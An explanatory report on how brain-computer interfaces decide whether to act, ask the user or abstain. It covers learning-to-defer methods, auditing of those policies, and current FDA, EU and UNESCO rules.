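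Measures of fatigue are uncertain. *Toward Neuroadaptive Communication Interfaces* (2026), a framework for speech and language support, lets a brain-based estimate of the user's state influence the interface only when the signal is good enough. Otherwise the interface relies on behaviour, such as response times and requests for help. It also changes its settings only between messages, so nothing shifts while the user is reading.

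### Learning to defer from labelled examples

In supervised learning to defer, a network trains on past cases in which the right answer is known. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat deferring as one more command that the network can choose. For a BCI, deferring would mean asking the user. If x is the brain signal, y the command the user wanted and m the user's answer as the device reads it, the loss for one example is

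loss = −log p(y | x) − 1[m = y] × log p(ask | x)

The term 1[m = y] is 1 if the device read the right answer and 0 if it didn't. The first part of the loss falls as the network gives more probability to the right command. The second part falls as the network gives more probability to asking, but only in examples where asking would have worked. Because all the probabilities add up to 100%, giving more to one of these options leaves less for the other.

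Suppose that, for signals like this one, the user wants the cup 80% of the time and the device reads 90% of answers correctly. The loss is lowest when the network assigns 42% (0.8/1.9) to the cup and 47% (0.9/1.9) to asking, so the device asks. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss leads to the best possible decisions, provided the network is flexible enough and has enough data.

This loss treats questions as free and all mistakes as equally bad. A more general version, also theirs, gives every option a cost:

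loss = −Σ_i (c_max − c_i) × log p(i | x)

Here c_i is the cost of choosing option i in that example, and c_max is the cost of the worst option. With the original costs for the cup, the options compare as follows.

| What the user wanted | Act | Ask | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup | 0 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Something else | 10 | 4.7 | 3 |

If the user wanted the cup, the loss pulls the network towards acting with a weight of 3 and towards asking with a weight of 1.7. If they wanted something else, it pulls towards asking with a weight of 5.3 and towards abstaining with a weight of 7. When 80% of similar signals mean the cup, the average weights are 2.40 for acting, 2.42 for asking and 1.40 for abstaining. The network therefore learns to ask, by a narrow margin, which matches the cost rule. It doesn't calculate a posterior, so a badly calibrated decoder matters less, but the designer still has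 to supply the costs.

Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on images, chest X-rays and offensive language, where the expert judges the same material as the machine. With a BCI, the expert is the user, who nearly always knows what they want. But most wrong answers come from the channel that carries the user's answer, which gets worse when the user is tired.

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) trained policies for experts whose accuracy changes over time. One version tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right. In an image-labelling task, they simulated experts from the accuracy records of three real annotators. For the simulated expert based on an annotator whose accuracy fell sharply towards the end of a session, the combined accuracy of person and machine rose from 90.4% with an ordinary policy to 93.7%. The gain was similar when they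 replayed that annotator's 200 real answers.

Most of the improvement came from learning when in a session the expert's accuracy tends to drop. Withholding all feedback about recent answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback helped more when the expert's accuracy dropped at an unexpected time, but it still added at most 0.58 points. A BCI user's periods of poor performance are probably less regular than an annotator's, so feedback may help BCI users more, but these results don't establish that.

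The policy that Mou and colleagues trained assigns more cases to the machine as the expert tires. That would be dangerous for an arm reaching for hot tea. If the device reads only 70% of a tired user's answers correctly and the decoder is 80% accurate, a policy that counts all errors equally lets the arm act. The expected loss is 8.0 for acting, 4.5 for asking and 3.0 for abstaining. A policy for a BCI therefore needs abstaining as a third option.

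A policy that has stopped asking the user also can't detect that the user has recovered, because it gets feedback on whether the user's answers are right only when it asks. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring now and then just to gather this feedback. A BCI could do this with harmless choices, such as which song to play.

### Charging for delays, questions and mistakes

Reinforcement learning can train a deference policy without examples labeled with the best decision. The device tries different decisions, receives a reward or a penalty, and gradually makes the decisions with higher rewards more often. A designer could set a penalty of 1 for each question, 10 for a wrong grasp and 3 for a missed one.

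Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Neural Evidence Representations for Time-Adaptive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, trained a simpler policy with only two options. Every quarter of a second, it either collects more EEG, which reduces its reward by 0.03, or outputs the decoder's best guess. A right output adds 0.6 to the reward and a wrong one subtracts 0.4. If the guess has probability p of being right, the expected reward for acting is 0.6p − 0.4(1 − p) = p − 0.4. Waiting another quarter of a second is therefore worthwhile if it is expected to raise p by more than about three percentage points. A wrong output leaves the reward 1 lower than a right one would, which equals the penalty for roughly eight seconds of waiting.

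Ten healthy people used the policy live, choosing among six flickering patterns in an augmented-reality headset. The system was right 90.3% of the time after an average of 1.8 seconds. The same decoder was right 70.3% of the time with a fixed 1.5 seconds of EEG and 91.7% with three seconds. Participants found the adaptive version less demanding than the fixed three-second version. The researchers trained the system on one participant and used it for all ten without further decoder fitting.

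The policy cannot abstain and must output something after three seconds. Under these rewards, acting on a guess with less than a 40% chance of being right loses points on average. If abstaining were allowed and scored zero, the policy could learn to abstain from such guesses.

Cao and colleagues also tried 125 combinations of rewards on recordings and found that the rate of information transfer hardly changed. This helps a designer who is unsure which values to use, but the rate combines speed and accuracy, so two policies with the same rate can make very different numbers of mistakes. That difference would matter to a user with a robot arm.

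Learning when to ask the user a question is harder than learning when to wait for more data. A recording includes the next quarter-second of EEG, so a computer can replay it and work out what would have happened if the policy had waited. But the recording can't show how the user would have answered a question. To train a policy that asks, engineers need either a live user, who has to put up with its early mistakes, or a simulated one, whose answers may be unrealistic.

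### Learning from corrections

Users already give feedback when they delete a wrong word. Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *X2T*, use these deletions to improve a typing interface as the person uses it. A network learns to predict whether the user will keep or delete a given choice. X2T then multiplies this prediction by the probability from the original decoder:

P(choice | signal) ∝ P(user keeps it | signal, choice) × P_decoder(choice | signal)

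Suppose the decoder gives "cup" 60% and "glass" 40%, and the network has learned that, after signals like this one, the user keeps "cup" 30% of the time and "glass" 70%. Multiplying the two percentages for each word gives 0.18 for "cup" and 0.28 for "glass". X2T selects "glass", with a probability of 61%.

Twelve people tested X2T by looking at one of eight words on a screen while a webcam estimated their gaze. The original interface became less accurate as lighting and head position changed, but X2T kept its accuracy and outperformed it for ten of the twelve people. Participants gave correct feedback in 98.6% of cases, either deleting a wrong word or keeping a right one.

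The BCI pilot had one participant, who had an ECoG implant and chose among four buttons. X2T identified the intended button in 60.7% of 300 attempts, compared with 46.3% for the original decoder on the same recordings. The original decoder never chose the top button, while X2T recognised 70.2% of attempts to select it.

The experiment was a weak test of learning from corrections. To save time, the computer automatically deleted every wrong choice, so the participant gave no feedback. X2T had also trained on 2,913 attempts from two recent sessions, while the original decoder had trained only on older data. Refitting the original decoder in the usual way with the newer data might have removed much of the difference.

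X2T learns which choice to make but doesn't learn when to defer. It does estimate the probability that a deference policy needs, which is how likely the user is to keep a choice, and it bases that estimate on the user's reactions instead of the decoder's confidence. A device could ask the user whenever the estimate was too low for the action in question, though Gao and colleagues didn't try this.

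Missing corrections would bias the estimate. Suppose the device is wrong 20% of the time and a tired user deletes only 60% of its mistakes. Only 12% of its choices are then deleted, so its estimated accuracy is 88%. For the original cup, it would act even though asking was slightly better. Gao and colleagues found that X2T still beat the original interface when they reversed a large share of the feedback at random. But random reversals affect right and wrong choices alike, while a tired user mainly leaves mistakes uncorrected. Their method also requires a way to delete that doesn't depend on the interface being trained, such as a physical button, which some BCI users can't press.

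### Error signals as rewards

If the user can't press a button, the ErrP could supply the feedback. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2015), twelve able-bodied people watched a device move towards a target that only they knew. The device was a cursor, a simulated robot arm or a real one, and it moved at random at first. After each movement, software checked the EEG for an ErrP and gave the device a reward of −1 if it found one and +1 if it didn't. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, used these rewards to estimate how good each movement was from each position.

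The detector was right only about 73% of the time, which is too low to cancel movements reliably in an accurate device. Learning can work with a noisier signal because it averages over many movements. If the detector is 74% accurate for both right and wrong movements, the average reward is 0.48 for a right movement and −0.48 for a wrong one. After several tries, the difference shows which movement is better.

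In runs of 100 movements, each device reached its target 12 to 13 times on average, compared with about 2 times with random movement. By the end, the cursor's path was about 1.2 times the shortest possible length, and the arms' paths were about 2 times. The arms also learned to reach targets that were not used to train the detector.

This method is slow because the device started from scratch for every target, and the user had to watch dozens of wrong movements. Iturrate and colleagues suggest storing what the device has learned and using ErrPs to select from it.

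It would also be hard to train the device when to defer using ErrPs alone. An ErrP after a grasp indicates that the arm should have held back, but when the arm holds back, there may be no clear event for the user's brain to react to. The device might learn that acting sometimes brings a reward of −1 and that abstaining never does, and so become too passive. The experiment did not test whether a needless question produces an ErrP.

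Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues list ten other publications that combine ErrPs with reinforcement learning. Only one, by Roset and colleagues, included a person with a spinal cord injury. Its decoder learned to open and close a device for the hand. Over four sessions, the decoder's accuracy rose towards that of the error detector, which was 64.2% for the injured participant and 68.8% for an able-bodied one.

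### Who has tested these methods

| Training method | What the system learned | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning to defer (Mozannar and Sontag; Mou and colleagues) | Whether to decide or defer | No BCI users; image and text tasks with simulated experts or recorded human answers |
| Reinforcement learning with charges (Cao and colleagues) | Whether to wait or act | Ten healthy people using EEG |
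| User corrections (Gao and colleagues) | Which word or button to select | Twelve people using gaze; one BCI user, with automatic corrections |
| ErrPs as rewards (Iturrate and colleagues) | Which way to move | Twelve able-bodied people using EEG |

None of these experiments trained a policy to choose between acting, asking and abstaining for a paralysed BCI user. So far, researchers have tested the parts of such a policy separately and mostly with other people.

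### Assistance games

In the four methods above, the designer or the data determine what counts as success. In an assistance game, the person and the machine share a goal that only the person knows. The machine uses everything the person does, including commands, corrections and silence, as evidence about the goal, and chooses the action with the best expected result for that goal.

This gives the machine a reason to ask without any special reward for asking. A question only wastes time if the machine is certain that the user wants the cup, but the answer could prevent a mistake if the machine might be wrong. The machine also has a reason to let the user stop it, since an attempt to stop the arm is evidence that the arm is doing the wrong thing. The user, in turn, has a reason to make their intent clear, for instance by steering wide of the glass to show that they want the cup.

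All of this depends on the machine's model of how the user behaves. Suppose a robotic arm highlights a cup of hot tea after assigning it a posterior probability of 80%, then gives the user two seconds to object. Its model assumes that users object to 90% of wrong choices and 5% of right ones. If the user does nothing, the odds that the cup is the right choice rise from 4:1 to 38:1, a probability of 97.4%, and the arm grasps it. But if the user is drowsy and would object to only 30% of wrong choices, silence raises the probability only to 84.4%. The true expected loss from the grasp is then 6.2, while the machine calculates about 1.0. The machine has a reason to ask only while it is uncertain, and the mistaken model removes that reason by making it overconfident.

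A similar failure occurs when the user's goal is missing from the model, like the unlisted pen beside the phone, because the arm becomes less likely to ask as it gets closer to the wrong object. Designers can make the model less certain, for example by treating the user's alertness as unknown. The machine then asks more often and needs more data from the user to learn when it can stop asking.

### Too few costly mistakes to learn from

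A learned policy needs examples of the mistakes it is supposed to prevent, but the worst ones should be rare. For the hot tea, acting is the best choice only if the chance of a wrong grasp is below 3.9%. Establishing that with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about 75 grasps in a row without a mistake, or 25 days at three cups a day. For the most dangerous cup, the limit is 1.5%, which would take about 200 grasps, or more than two months. The count would have to restart after every substantial change to the decoder.

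Asking the user before every grasp is safer but doesn't solve the problem. If the device misreads 10% of answers and 1.5% of its guesses are wrong, it records a "no" about 11% of the time. About 88% of those are misreadings, so the real mistakes are hard to pick out.

*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) uses active learning to address the shortage of human data. The system chooses the examples most worth labelling. The paper's theoretical results assume that some policy of the kind being trained fits the data perfectly, which is unlikely with noisy brain signals.

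Data from other users can help when people's signals are alike. The policy that Cao and colleagues trained on one person worked for nine others, but their interface used flickering patterns, which produce similar responses in most people. Gao and colleagues found that training on one person's handwriting signals didn't work for other people. Among four randomly chosen writers, an interface trained on one writer's letters was right 46% to 99.5% of the time for that writer and at most about 6% of the time for the others.

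With so little data, a simple policy is safer than a complex one. *Toward Neuroadaptive Communication Interfaces* argues that a small sample can't support complex individual policies, and favors a simple one whose choices a person can trace and that users and clinicians can override. For a BCI, this might mean learning one number per user that raises or lowers every threshold, while the designer sets how the thresholds for hot tea and an empty cup differ.

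### When the user adapts too

Users change how they use a device as the device changes. Gao and colleagues tested this by replaying gaze recordings. X2T was less accurate on recordings people had made with the original interface than on those they had made with X2T. The original interface did worse than X2T on the recordings made with X2T. People had adapted to the system they were using, and in this case the adaptation helped.

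The same process could undermine a deference policy. Suppose a user finds the questions tiresome and learns that imagining a movement very strongly stops the questions. The posterior rises, and the policy learns that this user rarely needs a question. But the user now produces the strong signal to avoid questions as well as to grasp the cup, and may do so even when the decoder has picked the wrong object.

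When the user and the policy both adapt, it is hard to tell from the results who has adapted to whom. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) examines experiments in which people controlled an interface with muscle signals while the decoder also adapted. The data show how person and decoder changed together, but in general they fit more than one account of how the person was adapting. A designer who relies on the wrong account may be surprised by how users respond when the policy changes. Keeping the policy fixed for days at a time and updating it in small steps would at least let the user settle and make each update's effect easier to see.

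Nagarajan calls a related failure neuroadaptive overfitting. The device adapts to something easy to measure, such as quick acceptance, and drifts away from what the user wants in the long run. A speech system that counts every accepted sentence as a success could learn to suggest bland phrases that a tired user won't bother to change. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*, expect corrections to make assistants more reliable over time. They also acknowledge the objection that constant checking is tiring. If users stop checking for that reason, the system gets its worst feedback when it most needs correction.

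### When a wrong correction becomes a training label

Self-recalibration refits the decoder during normal use to keep up with drift in the brain signals. *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a system that does this for T5, a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury who writes by attempting to move a pen. After each sentence, a language model corrects the decoded text. The system then treats the corrected text as what T5 meant, mixes it with older data and refits the decoder, which takes about nine seconds.

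In 15 sessions over 403 days, the self-recalibrating decoder got an average of 6.16% of words wrong, while a decoder left unchanged since the start got 26.51% wrong. It needed about ten sentences to recover most of the accuracy lost since the previous session. The language model was essential to recalibration. When the decoder trained on its own uncorrected output, it got 19.2% of characters wrong before any language correction, compared with 4.8% when it trained on text the language model had corrected.

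The language model's mistakes also become training labels, which can make the decoder less accurate. In a later analysis of the recordings, training on corrected text instead of the true sentences raised the share of wrong words from 2.05% to 3.68%, a small but real increase. When the researchers changed random letters in the true sentences used for training, the decoder's later errors rose almost in proportion to the number of changes. Errors rose much more slowly when a language model repaired the altered sentences first. The researchers expect label quality to be a minor concern in practice, because future decoders should be accurate and people will use them often.

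That is reasonable for random mistakes, which partly cancel out, but a language model's mistakes are not random. If it changes "Wren" to "when" every time, the labels train the decoder to read the signal for "Wren" as "when". Suppose the signal first favours "Wren" by 3 to 1, and repeated refitting reduces this to 1.5 to 1. If the device then learns that the user has a friend called Wren, and the prior odds for "when" fall to 2 to 1, the original decoder would get the name right and the refitted one would still get it wrong. The year-long test was unlikely to reveal this, because T5 copied sentences from a standard collection of text and never copied the same one twice.

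A deference policy can't be relied on to catch such a mistake, because refitting makes the decoder more confident in it. Each wrong label raises the posterior for "when" and makes the system less likely to ask the user. T15's system avoids much of this by training on sentences he has confirmed as correct. When a user can't confirm every sentence, the system could leave out any word on which the language model overrode the neural signal. It would learn more slowly from the words that are hardest to decode, but it wouldn't learn to mistake them for other words.

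### A proposal with hard limits outside the learned part

The following design is a proposal that none of the studies above has tested. It divides the policy into a fixed part and a learned part.

The fixed part of the policy covers acts that the user can't undo, such as pouring hot liquid, letting go of a full mug or sending a message to an employer. The user and a clinician agree on the list of these acts, and only they can change it. The device never performs a listed act without an explicit "yes" through a channel separate from the decoder, and for the most dangerous acts it requires two. Silence never counts as a "yes", and the rule stays the same however well the device has been working.

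The learned part handles everything else. It starts from hand-set thresholds and adjusts them within a narrow range, using recent corrections and signs of fatigue. It can make the device more cautious about an act on the fixed list, but never less cautious. For example, it can make the device abstain when the user seems drowsy. It changes only between sessions, and the device keeps the previous version so the user can go back to it. It doesn't learn from missing corrections unless there is evidence that the user was watching. It also doesn't learn from text that a language model has altered and the user hasn't confirmed. The device occasionally asks the user about a harmless choice to detect when their answers become more reliable.

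Some fixed rules have to favour acting over deferring. The system should obey "stop" even when the decoder gives it a low probability, whatever the learned policy recommends, and it should send a call for help without asking the user to confirm. "Doing nothing" also needs a definition for each situation, since an arm that is holding a full mug should keep holding it.

The fixed part can fail if its list is incomplete or if the sensors misidentify an act. Nobody will think of every act that can't be undone, and a camera may not be able to tell hot tea from cold. The device should therefore treat an unfamiliar act as irreversible until someone classifies it. The user will have to answer more questions in the first weeks, and most of that burden will fall on those who find answering hardest.

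## Auditing a deference policy

An auditor, who might work for a regulator, a hospital or an independent laboratory, could measure whether those extra questions prevent enough harm to justify the burden. The auditor can fairly easily record what the device did, but establishing what the user wanted is much harder.

### Counting mistakes by what they cost

A deference policy fails when it leads the system to act against the user's wishes, ask an unnecessary question, or ignore a command. Some of these failures do far more harm than others, so counting them isn't enough. Suppose an auditor observes two policies in 1,000 situations each and weights each failure by the harm assigned to it in the earlier cup examples.

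| Mistake | Cost of each | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong grasp, empty cup | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| Wrong grasp, hot tea | 40 | 0 | 15 |
| Needless question | 1 | 100 | 60 |
| Wrongful silence | 3 | 60 | 60 |
| Total mistakes | | 200 | 140 |
| Total cost | | 680 | 890 |

Policy B makes half as many wrong grasps, but its weighted error total is 31% higher because most of those grasps involve hot tea. That total can also mislead, since 600 needless questions would count as much as those 15 grasps of hot tea. The auditor should therefore publish every row and set a separate limit for acts that the user can't undo.

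Questions look more wasteful in hindsight than they are. If a well-calibrated decoder gives the hot tea a probability of 80%, the user will confirm its guess four times in five, even though asking was better than acting or abstaining. An auditor can judge the policy more fairly by running the same signals through a simpler one, such as always asking, and comparing the total harm from errors and interruptions. For questions the device never asked, the auditor has to estimate the answers from how accurately the device usually decodes that user's intent.

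### Averages that hide failures

A decoder can look more accurate if it abstains more often. An auditor should therefore measure accuracy at every level of coverage and mark the level at which the device runs in home use. Coverage can fall as the user tires, even if nobody changes a setting.

Overall accuracy can also hide a pair of commands that the decoder hardly distinguishes. Taking more readings may not fix this. Suppose a device has ten equally common commands. It decodes eight of them correctly 99% of the time and confuses the other two with each other half the time. Its average accuracy is 89%, but someone who mostly needs those two commands gets the right one only half the time. The auditor should report how often each command is mistaken for the other, because reading "stop" as "continue" is usually worse than the reverse.

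Small tests exaggerate how often the decoder confuses the worst pair of commands. If the user attempts each of ten commands 20 times, the decoder is wrong 10% of the time and all pairs are equally confusable, the 45 pairs average 0.44 confusions each. By chance, at least one pair will almost always have two or more. The auditor can avoid this bias by using half the data to find the worst pair and the other half to measure its confusion rate.

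Auditors also need to separate results by signal quality, diagnosis and language. An average of 20% of commands ignored can hide the fact that a device ignores 5% on good days and 50% on bad ones, if one day in three is bad. Diagnosis is harder to study because so few people have implants. If five users with ALS do better than five who have had a stroke, one or two unusual people could account for the difference, so each person's results are more informative than group averages. Bilingual users need tests in both languages, since the language model may be much weaker in one.

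### Words the device can't produce

Scores for speech BCIs are hard to compare because the tasks and vocabularies differ. Yang and colleagues point out that picking a word from a list, transcribing exact words and recovering the general meaning require different tests, even though all three produce text. A device limited to 50 words can decode every one correctly and still leave its user unable to say most things.

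Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, propose a score that takes vocabulary into account, called open-vocabulary mutual information (OVMI):

OVMI = C × I

C is the probability that a word the user wants is in the device's vocabulary. To calculate it, the auditor has to choose a reference list that gives how often the user is likely to want each word. I is the information, in bits, that the decoder's output gives about the intended word when that word is in the vocabulary.

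In an example from the paper, a user may want any of 1,000 equally likely words. System A's vocabulary has only 50 of them, but it decodes those perfectly. Each correct word provides log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, but the user wants one of the 50 only 5% of the time, so OVMI is 0.28 bits. System B's vocabulary has all 1,000 words, and it decodes them with 50% accuracy, which gives 3.98 bits. System A is more accurate within its vocabulary, but it produces the word the user wants only 5% of the time, compared with 50% for System B.

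Jayalath and colleagues applied the measure to published speech BCIs, using word frequencies from film and television subtitles as the reference. They expressed each score as a percentage of the information in a perfectly decoded word. The 50-word decoder in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* scored less than 7%, and the same study's 125,000-word decoder scored 72.0%. T15's system, as published in 2024, scored 93.7%.

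The choice of reference matters most for small vocabularies. When the reference was a core vocabulary for people who use communication aids, the 50-word decoder scored 40.4%. Designers chose the words in such small vocabularies for clinical needs, so the words cover much of what a patient might say to a nurse but little of what they might say to a friend. An auditor could build a reference from the user's own emails or messages, ideally from before they had the device, because anything they have written with it already reflects its vocabulary.

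OVMI has several gaps as an audit measure. It assumes that users stay silent when the word they want isn't in the device's vocabulary. They may try to say it anyway, and the decoder may output a different word. OVMI gives no credit for the wrong word, but it doesn't count the harm either. It also ignores paraphrasing. It scores words one at a time, so confusing "can" with "can't" counts the same as any other error between words of similar frequency. Because few studies publish their confusion matrices, Jayalath and colleagues had to assume that each decoder spreads its errors evenly over the wrong words, which would hide a pair of words that the decoder often confuses.

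### Removing the language model or the assistant

A high OVMI score doesn't show how much of the output came from the brain, because OVMI measures the whole system, including any language model. A 50-word decoder from 2021 scored 2.4% when it decoded isolated words and 4.7% when a language model processed its output.

An auditor can separate the user's contribution from the assistance by replaying the same recordings with the language model or the assistant switched off. They can also leave the assistance on and swap each brain signal for one from a different trial. If a speech device still produces fluent sentences after the swap, its fluency is not evidence that it is decoding the user's brain signals. For a robot arm, the swap shows how often the assistant would pick the right object by chance.

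These removal tests don't give a single percentage for the user's share of the accuracy. Suppose a speller gets 60% of letters right from the brain signal alone, 20% from the language model alone and 90% from both. Removing the language model lowers accuracy by 30 points and removing the signal lowers it by 70. Those drops total 100 points, more than the 90% accuracy of the full system, so the auditor should report all three results. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that language models may dominate the neural evidence in decoders aimed at words or meanings, so removal tests are especially important for those decoders.

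Replayed recordings can also mislead, because people steer differently when they expect help. One of the implanted users in Muelling and colleagues' tests had learned to wait for the assistant's camera, a habit that would only waste time without the assistant. The auditor therefore needs some live trials, with empty cups and all help switched off except obstacle avoidance.

### Finding out what the user wanted

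Only the user knows what they intended, so every audit relies on an approximation of that intent. Khajehnejad and colleagues say that researchers should treat the labels used to train decoders as design choices rather than fixed truth. Auditors should be equally cautious about the labels they use.

In a cued task, the auditor tells the user what to do and checks whether the device does it, so the auditor knows the right answer for every trial, including those in which the device stays silent. But cued tests tend to make a device look better than it is at home, because cues remove much of what makes daily use difficult. The user doesn't have to decide what they want, has no reason to change their mind and knows exactly when to start. Sentences from standard collections are also easier for a language model to predict than the names of the user's friends.

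Users can rate the device's output after the fact during ordinary use, as T15 does when he marks each sentence on his screen. These ratings miss times when the device wrongly stayed silent, because the user has nothing to rate, and mistakes the user was too tired to report. They also leave out anything T15 says with the rating screen switched off, and users may accept an assistant's choice as their own. These gaps tend to make the device look better than it is, although an annoyed user might also mark a nearly correct output as a failure.

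An auditor can plant test cases with known answers during ordinary use. The auditor could privately ask the user to request an open window at some point before lunch, then check whether the device recognised the request. With the user's consent, the device could also make an occasional harmless mistake on purpose, such as playing the wrong song, to test whether the user reports it.

An auditor can plant deliberate mistakes to estimate how many real ones the user's ratings miss. Suppose a user reports 30 wrong acts in a month and also catches 12 of 20 planted mistakes, or 60%. The device then probably made about 50 wrong acts. But with only 20 planted mistakes, the user's true detection rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which puts the number of wrong acts between about 37 and 83. The real number may be higher still if planted mistakes are easier to notice than real ones, or if knowing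 about the test makes the user more watchful. Too many planted mistakes would make the user trust the device less.

### How many trials are enough

Serious mistakes should be rare, so a short test will probably contain none. If the true rate of harmful acts were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A clean record over 300 trials rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but the rate could still be just below that, which for someone who gives 100 commands a day means about one harmful act a day on average.

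If no harmful acts occur in n trials, the upper limit on their rate is roughly 3/n. The table applies this to a person who gives 100 commands a day.

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no harmful act | Testing time at 10 seconds a trial |
|---|---|---|
| One a day | 300 | 50 minutes |
| One a month | 9,000 | 25 hours |
| One a year | 109,500 | About 300 hours |

A single harmful act in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the rate of harm to about 1.6%. To bring it back to 1%, the auditor would need about 470 trials in total, with no further harm.

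These figures are optimistic because trials from one session resemble each other. If the auditor runs ten sessions of 30 trials and results within a session have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The 300 trials then carry about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to nearly 4%. The number of people also matters, because even if none of ten participants has a serious problem with the device, as many as 26% of all users still might.

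Testing the hardest situations first makes better use of a limited number of trials. Suppose that nearly all harmful acts happen when the user is drowsy and the arm is near a hot drink, and that 2% of commands are given in those conditions. If 300 trials in those conditions produce no harm, the rate of harm there is below about 1%, so they add at most 0.02% to the overall rate, or one harmful act every 50 days. The auditor still has to test the other 98% of commands to check that they are as safe as assumed.

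Daily use can supply the larger numbers of commands. Fifty people who each give 100 commands a day would reach 109,500 commands in 22 days. Pooling their records works only if they all use the same version of the software and someone can recognise the harmful acts in the logs.

### What logs should hold and who should see them

For each decision, a log should record the probabilities of the leading options, with and without the language model or assistant. It should also record the threshold in force, the software version and what the device did. For each question the device asked, it should include the answer, the device's confidence in that answer and any later attempt to stop the act. It should include attempts that the device detected but didn't act on, since these are otherwise easy to miss. For shared control, it should also include the assistant's list of possible goals, so the auditor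 can check whether the object the user wanted was on it.

To repeat a decision without the language model, the auditor also needs the brain signals. T15's system produces about 875 million numbers in 9.5 hours of use. That much data is easy to store but harder to keep private, because a better decoder might extract words from old recordings that today's decoder can't. Even a log without brain signals can expose the user, because it lists the candidate words that the decoder rejected. Some of these may be private thoughts, and others may be words the user never had in mind.

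Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech 'wild west'* (2025) reports that UNESCO's standards define "neural data" as a new category that needs protection. A device could partly meet the needs of both privacy and auditing by keeping brain signals for a few minutes and then deleting them unless someone reports an incident. Saving only reported incidents would leave out mistakes nobody noticed, so the device should also save short random samples if the user agrees. The auditor could run the test software on the user's own equipment and take away only the totals.

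Users should be able to delete recordings, but the log should show that something was deleted. People may delete embarrassing errors first, which would make the device look more accurate than it is.

Comparing results by diagnosis requires health data as well. The EU's AI Act lets suppliers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that use such systems.

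### Binding rules

China approved an implantable brain-computer interface (BCI) for commercial use in March 2026, but according to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), none is commercially available in the United States. Americans with implanted BCIs therefore generally use them as experimental devices. The FDA says trials of these implants generally have to follow federal rules for significant-risk devices, including ethics review and informed consent. Manufacturers must also revalidate software after they change it.

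An experimental device can gain new uses after it is approved. Shryock (2026), in *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface*, reports that people using the company's experimental implant can now connect it to their own laptops, tablets and phones without separate FDA approval for each. This gives users more freedom, but a wrong click on a personal phone could send a message or a payment, and a test on a laboratory computer might not cover that risk.

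The EU's AI Act is binding, but a July 2026 amendment postponed its main duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* lists the duties, which include risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale. They apply to AI devices that an outside body must assess, in addition to the existing EU rules for medical devices. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may be exempt.

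Devices already on the market by August 2028 will have to meet the new duties only if their design later changes significantly. If a device's deference policy learns, it could be hard to judge whether that has happened. Each update may be small, but after a year the device may behave very differently from when it was sold.

The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component so that AI qualifies only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only assists the user or adds convenience doesn't count. A policy that stops an arm from spilling tea fits the definition. A manufacturer might argue that a language model suggesting phrases is only a convenience, although Taylor Wessing notes that such software can still be high-risk if its failure would endanger someone.

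These duties may change before they start. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the device rules to exempt medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, according to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that EU lawmakers rejected that change in May 2026 when they agreed on the AI Act amendment, but Taylor Wessing expects the wider revision of the device rules to reopen the question.

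### Advice from regulators and UNESCO

In its nonbinding May 2021 guidance on implanted BCIs, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe every alert the user receives and how the device turns on and off. If software controls a wheelchair or an artificial limb, the risk analysis should cover hazards from updates to the algorithm. The FDA also recommends testing in realistic home conditions and following participants for at least a year. Trials should record all adverse events, including those involving the robot arm or other device the BCI controls. A burn from a wrong grasp would count, but a command the device didn't act on probably wouldn't unless it led to harm.

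Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company that wants to sell an AI device describes the changes it plans to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some other changes still require a new application. A plan for a deference policy might state how far the device can move each threshold and which tests it must pass before an update reaches users.

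The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* includes an example model card. A model card is a short summary of an AI model, and it could include the results of an audit. The FDA has put the final guidance on the lower-priority part of its agenda.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It entered into force that month (Smedley, 2025), but it is non-binding guidance that countries can use as a basis for national policy (UN News, 2025). It covers neurotechnology from design to disposal, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, and is meant for companies and researchers as well as governments. It also deals with mental privacy, transparency and consent (MIT Media Lab, *Ethics of neurotechnology*).

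### What the rules leave out

None of these rules or recommendations appears to set a maximum rate for wrong acts, needless questions or wrongful silence. They also don't seem to require manufacturers to show how well a decoder's confidence matches its accuracy, or to test a device without its language model. The FDA's guidance on BCIs doesn't cover devices without implants, such as EEG spellers, and the agency asks their manufacturers to consult it individually.

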